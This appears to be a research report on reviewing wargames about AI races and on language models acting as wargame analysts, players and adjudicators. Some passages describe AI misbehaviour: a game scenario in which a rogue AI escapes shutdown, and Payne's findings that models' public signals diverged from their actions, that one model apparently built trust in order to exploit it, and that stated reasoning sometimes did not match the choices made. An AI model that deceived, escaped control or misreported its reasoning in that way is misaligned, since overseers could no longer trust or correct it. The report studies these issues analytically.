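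None of the players recorded a probability for the decision that mattered most. According to one of the US players, Alphabet thought it "reasonably likely" that its AGI would not destroy everyone. That could mean 60% or 95%, and the difference matters a great deal when the alternative is to let another country win. The same player described the temptation of "slim possibilities of winning" and regretted having helped to break the agreement. The regret may be justified, but nobody can test that without knowing what the player thought the odds were at the time.

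Alphabet's player thought the biggest mistake was pursuing AGI in the open. The facilitator agreed that Alphabet should have kept the work secret, but said this was no longer possible once the company had committed its researchers. The facilitator also thought dice should have decided whether secrecy worked, but said the move had come as a surprise, so there were no recorded odds to show how much secrecy would have helped. The player also reported not understanding how secret actions worked and not realising that AGI needed one more step after the research. A reviewer would probably learn more from these two problems, which didn't depend on luck.

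The accounts also differ in what they leave out. The facilitator describes an American strategic nuclear attack on China. None of the three players mentions it, not even the one from the US team, who describes offering to submit to China and then backing Alphabet when the offer failed. That player may have thought the attack unimportant, or a teammate may have ordered it. Anyone comparing the memo with the adjudicator's record would at least have had reason to ask about the omission.

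Memory was also a problem. Alphabet's player wrote a few days after the game, using notes and the chat history, and warned that some details might be wrong. China's player had forgotten some of the smaller changes of plan. The most precise passages are the moves that players copied from the chat. China's moves include the points spent, such as three points of military power for the attack on Alphabet.

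Accounts of the AI Futures Project's exercise have similar strengths and gaps. Adler, who played the AI, states the goal that dice assigned to it, so readers can judge the AI's moves by that goal rather than by human interests. Another player wrote on the day of the game, while memories were fresh, and compared it with an earlier one. In the earlier game, a cautious US government led an international pause and humans won easily. In the later one, China was the cautious country and the AIs won easily. The player concluded that China has much less leverage than the US to bring about a pause. That may be true, but one run of each version isn't enough to separate the effect of China's weaker position from the choices of the people playing China, and one of the organisers thought China could have been bolder.

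This player also withheld their role because of the Chatham House Rule, which lets people use what they heard at a meeting but not identify who said it. Readers can't tell whether the account comes from the winner or one of the losers, so they can't allow for how each tends to explain a result.

*Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* was written about a year after the game it describes, in which the players unplugged all the servers and still lost. Its author now thinks the players hurt their chances by switching off the AIs that might have been able to compete with the rogue one, and by acting as if they had plenty of time. The author doesn't mention whether anyone proposed keeping some of those AIs running, or how likely the players thought it was that copies of the rogue AI had already escaped. If they had put that chance at 2%, their main error may have been overconfidence, whereas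 at 40% the question would be why they switched off every AI that might have helped them.

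## Does structured reflection improve later decisions?

A memo may expose an error in one game without making the player better at the next. Most of the evidence that reflection helps comes from after-action reviews, which usually involve discussion with other people. These reviews improve later performance on many kinds of task. Much less research has tested whether they improve judgement under uncertainty, and there seems to be no published test of individual memos in a game about AI.

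### After-action reviews

A 2013 meta-analysis combined 46 samples with 2,136 participants, counting some teams as single participants. People and teams performed better with reviews than without them, by an average of d = 0.67. Keiser and Arthur later analysed 61 studies and found an average of d = 0.79. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person who has had reviews does better than about 75% of those who haven't by the first estimate, and about 79% by the second. The 2013 researchers call their result a 25% improvement, but that number matches the rise from the 50th percentile to the 75th, not a 25% increase in scores.

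In 29 of the 46 samples, researchers only compared the same people before and after, so ordinary practice could explain some of the gain. But the other 17, which had a separate comparison group, showed a similar effect (d = 0.72), although researchers often did not assign people to the groups at random. Without three samples that had extremely large effects, the average falls to 0.54. The effect was also larger when someone rated the performance (1.07) than when researchers used objective measures such as game scores (0.58). Even the lower figures are good for sessions that averaged 18 minutes.

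QIC-WD's *After-Action Reviews*, a summary of Keiser and Arthur's findings for child welfare agencies, reports that reviews work particularly well when people have an objective record of the event rather than relying on memory. This supports checking a memo against a log, though records mattered less when an expert led an individual's review. Teams did better when they led their own reviews. The 2013 researchers had found much larger effects with a facilitator (0.75) than without one (0.25), but the lower figure came from only two small samples. In the later analysis, the amount of structure in a review made little difference.

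The record used in a debrief usually shows what people did. Keiser's *A systematic review of technology in the after-action review (or debrief)* covers 91 studies, in which technology mostly helped to run the task or give feedback on it. A video can show a team halting a deployment, but not that the team estimated the danger at 20%.

These averages also leave out people who reflect alone with no other source of information. The 2013 researchers counted a review only if it drew on at least two sources, such as several team members, or one person and a video, and they specifically excluded diaries. A memo written from memory would not qualify, though one that the player checks against the log and the adjudicator's record might.

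### Better performance without better judgement

Researchers have studied reviews held after tasks such as newborn resuscitation, soldiers' navigation and factory production. In much of this work, people soon find out whether they did the right thing, and repeating the same action usually gives the same result. In the halt example, by contrast, the right decision usually looks wrong afterwards.

Suppose a team halts, learns that the system was safe, and holds a review. It concludes that it was too cautious and decides to deploy next time. If the next system also has a 20% chance of being dangerous, deploying doubles the team's expected loss from 10 to 20. But there is an 80% chance that the system will be safe and the team will lose nothing instead of 10. A researcher who compared each team's scores in the two games would therefore count most such teams as improved. Only the average over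 many teams would show that the review had made their decisions worse.

Reviews can also go wrong by covering only part of what happened. In *After-Event Reviews*, Ellis and Davidi (2005) studied 98 soldiers on a navigation course in an elite Israeli unit. Each soldier memorised a route and walked it alone without a map, and a commander then spent about 15 minutes reviewing the exercise with him. Commanders in one company asked only about failures, as was usual in the unit, while those in the other also asked which decisions had led to successes.

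Over three increasingly difficult exercises, the average score of the company that reviewed both successes and failures rose from 46 to 76, while the score of the company that reviewed only failures rose from 54 to 71. The difference in improvement was of borderline statistical significance (the reported test statistic gives p of about 0.055). The company that improved more had started lower, so it had more room to improve. Because the army would not let the researchers assign soldiers individually, other differences between the two companies could also have affected the result.

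In interviews, ten soldiers from each company at first named about seven causes for a failure but only about four for a success. After one company spent a week reviewing both its successes and its failures, its soldiers named about seven causes for a success too, while soldiers in the other company still named about four. When the other company switched to reviewing both, its number also rose to about seven.

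So people may need prompting to ask why something went well, especially in a wargame, where winners are likely to overlook their luck. But a longer list of causes isn't necessarily more accurate, as the passers-by showed when they explained their choice among identical stockings. Ellis and Davidi also limit their conclusions to tasks with definite right and wrong answers, or at least clear feedback. They could not compare holding a review with holding none, because the army rejected that too.

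### Memos in a classroom wargame

*Can't Get No (Dis)Satisfaction* (Raymond, 2014) comes closest to testing memos in a wargame. Raymond's introductory international relations course had 34 students, most of them in their first year. For eight weeks they played Statecraft, an online simulation in which teams run fictional countries. They trade, build armies, negotiate treaties and try to keep domestic groups happy. A new factory, for example, pleases capitalists but annoys environmentalists.

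Raymond had read Daniel Kahneman's warning that people judge decisions by their outcomes instead of the process behind them, and he expected repeated practice at making decisions to weaken this habit. Kahneman attributes the habit to hindsight bias, though it is closer to what this report calls outcome bias.

Each turn, every student wrote a memo of at least 300 words about what the team had achieved in the previous turn and what it wanted to do next. In each of four pre-mortems, the students wrote a brief history of an imagined disaster, then met their teammates to reconsider the plan. Six surveys measured their satisfaction with their team's results and the way it made decisions.

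| Survey question | First survey: satisfied | First survey: dissatisfied | Last survey: satisfied | Last survey: dissatisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Results of the previous turn | 92% | 0% | 72% | 14% |
| The team's decision process so far | 86% | 3% | 84% | 10% |

Only 14 of the 34 students ever said they were dissatisfied with anything the surveys asked about. Teams with more dissatisfied students did not earn noticeably more or fewer points. The comments suggest that students complained mostly about communication. One student objected to two teammates who ignored everyone else and described two others as "bobble heads".

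Satisfaction with results fell by 20 points, while satisfaction with the process barely changed. This is weak evidence that students were judging the two separately. Only 30 students answered the first survey and 26 the last, so a handful of people account for the fall. The questions also covered different periods, so a student could be unhappy with the last turn and still think the team had decided well over the whole game.

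Raymond judged the surveys an inadequate way to measure bias. The class was small, and nearly everyone was satisfied from the start, which left little room to detect a change. More basically, satisfaction is not a measure of bias. A student who was happy with a good process would have given the same answer as one who was happy because the team was winning. And because the whole class wrote memos and did pre-mortems, even a clear change could have come from the game, the lectures or getting to know teammates.

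At the end, students rated how much the exercises had helped them get more out of Statecraft. Memos averaged 3.07 out of 5, with 13 of 30 students agreeing that they helped and 10 disagreeing. Pre-mortems averaged 3.56, with 17 of 27 agreeing and 4 disagreeing. The students may have preferred pre-mortems because there were fewer of them, or because they did them with their teammates. Students can also learn from an exercise they dislike. Unlike the memo proposed in the previous section, these memos didn't require students to record probabilities or rejected options, or to check their memories against a log.

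Raymond proposed a future study in which students would evaluate fictional decisions before and after the game. Each example would describe how someone made a decision and how it turned out. If students relied less on outcomes in their second evaluations, the simulation might have reduced their bias. This is a much better measure, but the study would still need a comparison group, because people may answer differently the second time they take any test.

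### Games that teach about bias

Better evidence that a game can reduce bias comes from Sirius, a research programme funded by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. *Missing* (Symborski, Barton and colleagues, 2014) describes a detective game from the programme in which a neighbour, Terry Hughes, has disappeared. The opening suggests foul play, and the player searches Terry's apartment for clues. A red smear on the refrigerator fits an abduction, while a gap in a row of suitcases suggests a planned trip. The game records which clues the player concentrates on.

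After each of three episodes, players get an after-action review that explains the biases, shows how biased their choices were, and suggests ways to do better. For instance, a player who saw only signs of a kidnapping learns about the evidence they missed. The feedback is based on how the player searched, so a lucky guess about Terry doesn't improve it.

*Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015) tested this game and a sequel in two experiments, with 243 and 238 people. Each person either played a game for about an hour or watched a 30-minute video about the same biases. The table shows how much bias fell (measured by d) immediately afterwards and two or three months later.

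| Bias | Game: immediately | Game: later | Video: immediately | Video: later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias blind spot (thinking oneself less biased than others) | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Confirmation bias | 1.09 | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Fundamental attribution error (blaming character and overlooking the situation) | 1.12 | 0.72 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Anchoring | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Projection (assuming that others think and feel as one does) | 1.11 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.14 |
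| Representativeness (judging how likely something is by how typical it seems) | 1.51 | 1.05 | 1.80 | 1.09 |

These effects compare people's scores before and after training, with no untrained group, so some of the improvement may come from taking similar tests repeatedly. They can't be compared directly with the 0.67 for after-action reviews. Still, people's improvement extended to kinds of problem they hadn't practised. The detective game taught players about three forms of confirmation bias, and they also improved on three it hadn't covered (d = 0.79 immediately and 0.65 two months later).

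In the first experiment, people who watched the video scored higher on naming and telling apart the biases than people who played the game (69 out of 100 versus 59), but the players gave less biased answers. A memo form that only defines outcome bias may therefore reduce it less than one that shows players how their ratings changed after they learned the result.

Symborski and colleagues, an independent team, report that the detective game reduced errors by 25% among 54 students and 27% among 29 intelligence analysts. Among the students who returned eight weeks later, the improvement in recognising the biases had fallen from 37% immediately after the game to 25%. Only 11 analysts returned, too few to draw conclusions about the profession.

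People can look less biased when they know a test is about bias, so Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) hid the test in their study, *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*. They offered the detective game to graduate students at a French business school, who also had to solve an unannounced case in one of their courses. The students weren't told that the two were connected. In the case, modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, they had to decide whether a racing team should compete on a cold day. The potential rewards favoured racing, but students who compared two graphs could see that the engine was almost certain to fail.

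Of the 108 students who had not yet played the game, 72.2% chose to race, which was the worse choice, compared with a smaller majority (58.8%) of the 182 who had played. According to the paper's abstract, trained students were 29% less likely to make the worse choice, but these rates imply a reduction of about 19% (13.4 percentage points), or one better decision for every seven or eight people trained.

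The researchers used the dates students had signed up for instead of assigning the training at random, and more careful students might have signed up earlier. When the researchers compared only students who had played within three days before or after the case, the gap was larger (48.0% against 72.7%), which makes that explanation less likely. The study was not preregistered, and PsyPost's *Rewiring decision making* points out that the evidence comes from a single field experiment.

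Students also explained their choices in writing. Trained students gave fewer arguments for racing than untrained students (an average of 1.45, compared with 2.07), but not significantly more arguments against it. Sellier and colleagues acknowledge that students may have written these arguments to justify a choice they had already made. Post-game memos have the same problem.

The Sirius results are the best evidence here that feedback on one's own reasoning can improve a different decision. But the two games did not target outcome bias, hindsight bias or overconfidence about forecasts. Of the six biases they did target, projection is the closest to mirror-imaging, a common wargaming error, and the training effect on projection had halved after three months.

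### Pre-mortems and feedback on confidence

In some settings, a pre-mortem reliably makes people less confident in a plan, but lower confidence isn't always an improvement. In *The premortem*, Collins describes an experiment by Veinott and colleagues in which 178 students assessed a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak. Imagining that the plan had failed reduced their confidence about twice as much as listing its pros and cons, or only its cons. After the students came up with solutions, confidence recovered the most in the pre-mortem group. Nobody carried out the plan, so we can't tell which level of confidence was right.

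In another exercise of this kind, students listed reasons they might do badly on an exam. Sanna and Schwarz reported in 2004 that students who did this first were no longer overconfident about the exam, but Munnich, Ortega and colleagues failed to reproduce the result in *Reducing the Overconfidence Effect and Planning Fallacy* (2018).

Giving people their results may not be enough either. Tournament chess players have precise, public ratings of their strength. Association for Psychological Science's *Is Overconfidence Avoidable?* reports a 2025 study by Heck and colleagues in which players overestimated their own strength by 89 rating points on average. Under the standard rating formula, a player with an 89-point advantage is expected to score about 63% against their opponent. The weakest players overestimated themselves the most. These players were still overconfident after years of public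 feedback, so a Brier score at the end of a wargame probably won't eliminate overconfidence either.

Whether a score helps people may depend on what they receive with it. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) cites research in which feedback based on one scoring rule failed to improve people's calibration. The two-minute briefing in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* helped officials, but it told them which way to adjust, and they took the survey immediately afterwards.

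Some of the newest tests involve AI models instead of people, with mixed results. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), AI agents estimated whether their solutions to programming tasks had worked. Telling them to look for bugs before estimating reduced the typical gap between their confidence and their success rate from 42 to 30 percentage points for a GPT model, and from 37 to 24 for a Claude model. But in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025), a prompt that included a pre-mortem did not significantly change the accuracy of models' forecasts. Looking for bugs in finished code may be easier than imagining how a forecast could fail. Neither result shows how the same instructions would affect a human player.

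### A trial of memos

An organiser could run a randomised trial to test whether memos help. Every team would play a game like the halt scenario and keep a decision log. The organiser would then randomly assign each team to a memo group or an essay group. Players in the memo group would write the two-part memo and check it against the log, while players in the essay group would spend the same amount of time writing freely about what they had learned. Both groups would hold the same hotwash.

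The essays control for the possibility that any extra thinking about the game might help. Gandhi (2021) used similar controls in a set of studies on pre-mortems, which compared imagining failure with imagining success, more neutral reflection, and doing nothing. Another option would be to have each team play some games with memos and some without. *Improving Planning*, a thesis on pre-mortems, used that design with 52 army cadets, whose teams did three field exercises with a pre-mortem and three with a standard military method. The design suits pre-mortems because each is meant to improve one plan, but it would suit memos badly because their lessons should carry over into the games without memos.

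A few weeks later, all the teams would play a different scenario, run by staff who don't mention memos. The organiser would ignore who won and measure three things:

- **Outcome bias.** Each player rates ten short, fictional decisions, much as Raymond proposed. Five end well and five end badly, and chance determines which. The more a player's ratings depend on the endings, the more biased the player is.
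- **Missed options.** The scenario includes a cheap and accurate safety test, but the adjudicator mentions it only to teams that ask whether they can find out more.
- **Calibration.** Players forecast what the other teams will do, so their scores don't depend on the adjudicator's opinions about AI.

The organiser should also check that memos don't just make players more cautious. In half of the second games, the chance of danger could be low enough that deploying the system is the better choice. If memos improve judgement, the memo group should halt more often than the group without memos when the chance of danger is high, but no more often when it is low.

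If memos halve the outcome bias that Aiyer and colleagues found in ratings of a physician's decision, a study with about 35 players in each group and ten cases per player would have an 80% chance of detecting the reduction. This assumes that players differ moderately in how biased they are. The organiser would need more players if teammates tend to give similar ratings.

Testing for missed options requires a much larger trial because each team gives only one answer. If 30% of teams in the essay group ask about the test, and memos double that to 60%, the organiser needs about 42 teams in each group to detect the difference equally reliably. With four teams in each game and each team playing twice, the trial would take 42 games, about as many as the Intelligence Rising facilitators ran in four years. Teams in the same game would also have to be kept from overhearing one another.

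A college that runs the same game with several classes every year could manage this sooner. It could start with the cheaper test of outcome bias. If players who write memos still rate lucky decisions as highly as players who write essays do, there would be little reason to pay for the larger trial. If the memo writers rate those decisions lower, the larger trial could show whether they also make better decisions or only judge past ones more fairly.

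## What can language models add to the record of a game?

A busy control team may not have time to check a memo. Someone has to compare every remembered probability with the log, note the odds before each ruling, and find readers who don't know how the game ended. Language models, the technology behind chatbots, could do some of this work. They can also play the game and write down far more of their reasoning than a human team would.

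Wargamers have used language models as analysts, players, opponents and adjudicators. Researchers have measured how well models forecast an opponent's moves and how consistently they rule on players' actions. There is less evidence for their use as analysts, and some of the uses that would help most with memos have only been proposed.

### Models as analysts

The US Naval War College tried using models to help analyze Global 21, a game with over 700 participants that ran for nine 20-hour days. Compton, Sampson and Mroszczyk, in *Rethinking Wargame Design and Analysis in the Modern Age*, describe how analysts fed the game's data into MAGE, an AI system from the Air Force Wargaming Institute, which helped identify key findings during play. The staff kept these findings separate from the analysts' own, then compared the two sets. The separation was sensible, since an analyst who reads the model's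 list first may anchor on it. But the comparison can't show whether a finding that appears only on the model's list is a mistake or something the analysts missed.

Compton and colleagues conclude that such tools are improving but can't yet handle the complexity of wargame data. The tools can have trouble identifying why a decision mattered, combining information from different sources, and separating important events from the background of a large battle. Two of the three had already urged caution in *Too Much Tech Can Ruin Wargames* (Compton, Mroszczyk and Tattar, 2025), so they may have been quicker than enthusiasts to notice failures.

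A language model's summary could also blame a commander for a decision someone else made. While a combat simulation ran in Global 21, a few players acted as "Battle Watch" officers and made tactical decisions on behalf of their commanders. Several analysts had to work out which decisions came from these officers and which from the commanders and their staffs.

*Applying artificial intelligence techniques to improve wargaming design and delivery* (ITEC, 2025), a conference abstract, proposes using models to search players' discussions for the key moments and decisions. This could save a lot of reading, but a summary of what the team discussed won't mention the second safety test in the halt example, because nobody brought it up. The US Air Force went further and used an AI-powered platform, WarMatrix, in a March 2026 wargame. *Air Force Completes GE 26 Wargame, Debuts WarMatrix Platform* (Jamison,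 2026) describes it as capturing key decisions and evidence. *US Air Force debuts operational AI wargame system* (Stassis, 2026) quotes the service's claim that it provides "transparency, auditability and speed". These descriptions don't measure how complete the platform's record is.

Players who use AI assistants also unintentionally leave a record in their chat logs. In April 2025, the CIA and In-Q-Tel, a technology investor that works with US intelligence agencies, ran a game in which six players had assistants. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025) reports that everyone who answered the survey thought their assistant "seemed accurate", though this was only their impression. Three-quarters said it had suggested a course of action they hadn't considered. (Three-quarters of six isn't a whole number, so presumably only four people answered.) The chat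 logs may be more useful than the survey because they show what each player asked during the game. A reviewer could use them to check a memo's claim that the player had compared several options, but they don't show how likely the player thought anything was.

The safest use of a model on memos is to check the probabilities players remember against the log, because a person can confirm any mismatch in seconds. Deciding whether a remark such as "we paid 10 for nothing" shows outcome bias takes judgement, so an organiser should first compare the model's labels with those of human coders.

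The percentage of labels on which they agree can mislead. Epstein (2026), in *Thumb on the scale*, cites research in which GPT-4's verdicts on chatbot answers matched people's preferences more than 80% of the time, but also a later study in which high agreement concealed large differences in scores. Suppose human coders find outcome bias in 10 of 100 memos. A model that never finds any agrees with them on 90 memos. A second model catches 8 of the 10 but also flags 12 sound memos, so it agrees on only 86, although it is the only one of any use. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance would produce if each coder kept the same number of labels but handed them out at random:

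- First model: (0.90 − 0.90) / (1 − 0.90) = 0
- Second model: (0.86 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74) ≈ 0.46

Human coders may also be biased, especially if they know how the game ended. The model may have an outcome bias too, which is easy to test by giving it the same log entry many times with different endings to the game.

### Models as players

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers: Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played one against a copy of itself, which makes 21 games. Every turn had three steps:

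1. The model assessed the situation, its own abilities and the opponent's credibility.
2. It forecast the opponent's next action and stated its confidence.
3. It chose a public signal and a private action, which didn't have to match, and explained any gap between its forecast and its action.

Neither side could see the other's current move when it chose its own. The models' writing is close to an ideal decision log because it records their beliefs before anyone knew what would happen. Over 329 turns they wrote about 780,000 words, roughly three times as many as in the recorded deliberations of President Kennedy's advisers during the Cuban Missile Crisis.

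Payne scored each action on an escalation ladder, but the models saw only verbal descriptions of the actions. Nuclear signalling starts at 125, the use of tactical nuclear weapons at 450, and all-out nuclear war is 1,000. In the table, a positive bias means opponents escalated more than the model had forecast.

| Model | Average forecast error (points) | Average bias (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 | −6 |
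| GPT-5.2 | 97 | +43 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 | −55 |

Payne considers the models generally accurate in games without a deadline. But an average error of 85 points is hard to judge without a simple forecast to compare it with, such as "the opponent will repeat its last move". The averages also obscure some very large misses when a deadline was near. On turn 11 of a 12-turn game, Claude was well ahead and expected GPT-5.2 to make a nuclear demonstration (250). GPT-5.2 instead threatened a strategic nuclear strike (850) and won. Claude had treated GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a sign of weakness, but the losing side had little reason to hold back with one turn left.

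The tournament also shows why a record should keep decisions separate from results. GPT-5.2 twice ended a game in all-out nuclear war (1,000), but it had chosen 950 in one case and 725 in the other. The game's random accidents, which sometimes made an action more extreme, raised both choices to 1,000. The paper's main text explains this, but three of its footnotes describe GPT-5.2 as having chosen all-out war.

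At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of Payne's games. In the War on the Rocks games, nuclear use came only after the designers gave one state an explicit objective. The essay therefore suggests that escalation may depend on the objectives a game sets, not on the models' dispositions. It also notes that players in its games could write any move they liked, while those in Payne's chose from a menu.

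| | Players set their own goals | Designers set a goal |
|---|---|---|
| Players write their own moves | War on the Rocks, first two versions: no nuclear attacks | War on the Rocks, third version: nuclear attacks |
| Players choose from a menu | Missing | Payne: tactical nuclear use in 95% of games |

No version combined a menu of escalating options with players who set their own goals, so nobody can tell whether the menu would still lead to nuclear use in that case. Each version also ran only a few times. If a version ran three times without nuclear use, the true rate of nuclear use could still be as high as 63%, because a rate that high would produce three games in a row without it about 5% of the time.

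Objectives and dispositions may both matter. In one of Payne's scenarios, two copies of GPT-5.2 played 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling, while Claude and Gemini reached strategic nuclear threats in a game of 16 turns. Each pairing played only one game, so to separate the causes, researchers would need to run all four combinations many times with several models. AI players make this practical because hundreds of games can take hours instead of years, but even a thousand runs of one model would reflect only that model's dispositions.

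### Models as adjudicators

Epstein tested how much an AI adjudicator's rulings depend on the method it follows, using 378 actions from nine scripted games about an AI security incident. For each action, a player stated the odds of success, the adjudicator turned them into a target number, and a roll of a twenty-sided die decided the result. Epstein kept the actions and dice rolls the same and changed only the ruling. The table shows how many results changed when the same model ruled on the same actions a second time.

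| Method | Opus 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| The model adjusts a number from the rulebook | 2.9% | 6.1% |
| The model sets the number itself | 15.9% | 13.5% |

When a model sets the number itself, about one action in seven succeeds or fails depending on which run of the model made the ruling. Players who rate their decisions by these results are partly rating noise. Human adjudicators may be no more consistent, but Epstein did not have people rule on the same actions. The study also can't show which rulings were right, since even a fixed rulebook, which gives the same answer every time, can be wrong.

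A panel of four models reversed 40 of the rulebook's 378 results, but an organiser could easily overlook the changes because 24 failures became successes and 16 successes became failures, so the total number of successes rose by only 8. The models' stated confidence, which never fell below 0.56, didn't help to find the fragile rulings, and disagreement within the panel was almost unrelated to which results changed (r = 0.02).

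Some of the exercise's published conclusions were more fragile than others. One depended on 15 rulings, and the number of games in which it held changed every time a model repeated its rulings. Another depended on 190 rulings and held in all nine games, except in one repeat, when it held in eight. A sponsor's report could list how many rulings each conclusion depends on, whether the adjudicator is a person or a model.

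A calibration check would also be uninformative under Epstein's rulebook, because players' forecasts help set their odds of success. A player who claims a 60% chance needs to roll a 9 or higher, which happens 60% of the time, and a player who claims 90% needs a 3 or higher, which happens 90% of the time. Before any bonuses, every player is therefore perfectly calibrated, however unrealistic their beliefs. Players claimed an average chance of 58.5%, but bonuses, mostly for the arguments they listed, raised the actual average to 74.3%, so as a group they would look underconfident.

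### Models as opponents

In November 2025, George Mason University's National Security Institute had ChatGPT play Russia against 15 NATO defence attachés and other senior military representatives. The game began with a Russian drilling platform in Norwegian waters near Svalbard and covered about 24 hours in five turns. Attachés and outside experts on Russia found much of the AI's behaviour realistic, including its use of deniable pressure short of open conflict, but they found it more measured than the real Russian leadership. The instructions may explain this restraint, since they penalised escalation and included little about President Putin's personal style. The model, ChatGPT 4.0, was also much older than those in Payne's tournament.

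The experts' complaint about the AI's explanations matters more for the record of a game. Each turn, the AI had to give a rationale of two or three sentences and a line on the view of each Russian institution. These explanations mostly described what a move achieved, not why the AI had chosen it over another, but the organisers had never asked it to explain that choice. They now propose a "decision audit" in which the AI lists the alternatives it considered and explains why it rejected them and how its choice serves its objectives. A human team would put something close to this in a decision log, but the proposal still needs testing.

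### Whether a model's reasons explain its choices

A longer explanation would help only if it reflects how the model reached its decision. War on the Rocks lists inconsistent and falsely reported reasoning among the known problems with AI players, so a model's account deserves some of the same suspicion as a person's.

In Payne's design, the models wrote their assessments before acting, so hindsight could not affect them as it can affect human memos written after a game. Each assessment could also influence the choice that followed. But some warnings didn't match the model's action or forecast. Claude wrote in one game that it "may be under-weighing the risks" of escalation, then escalated to a strategic nuclear threat on the same turn. Gemini warned that an opponent's empty threats might hide a real attack, but still forecast something milder. A person can also see a risk and accept it,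 so these cases don't prove that the written reasons were false. But they show that a warning in the log is weak evidence that the warning affected the decision.

Some of Payne's conclusions can be checked by counting moves and don't depend on the models' explanations. Claude's actions matched its signals 84% of the time at low levels of escalation, but at middle levels they went beyond its signals 70% of the time. The further claim that Claude was deliberately building trust to exploit it relies partly on what the model wrote about itself. Payne makes a similar reservation about Gemini, which wrote that it was unpredictable on purpose.

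The tournament did not test whether the stated reasons drove the choices, but researchers could test this more easily with models than with people. They could repeat the matched-briefing test for anchoring hundreds of times with one model. If the figure in the briefing changed the model's decisions but never appeared in its explanations, the explanations would be leaving out a cause. Researchers could also borrow from the choice blindness experiments and replace the model's written assessment with the opposite one just before the model acts. If the model usually made the same move anyway, the assessment probably had little effect on the decision.
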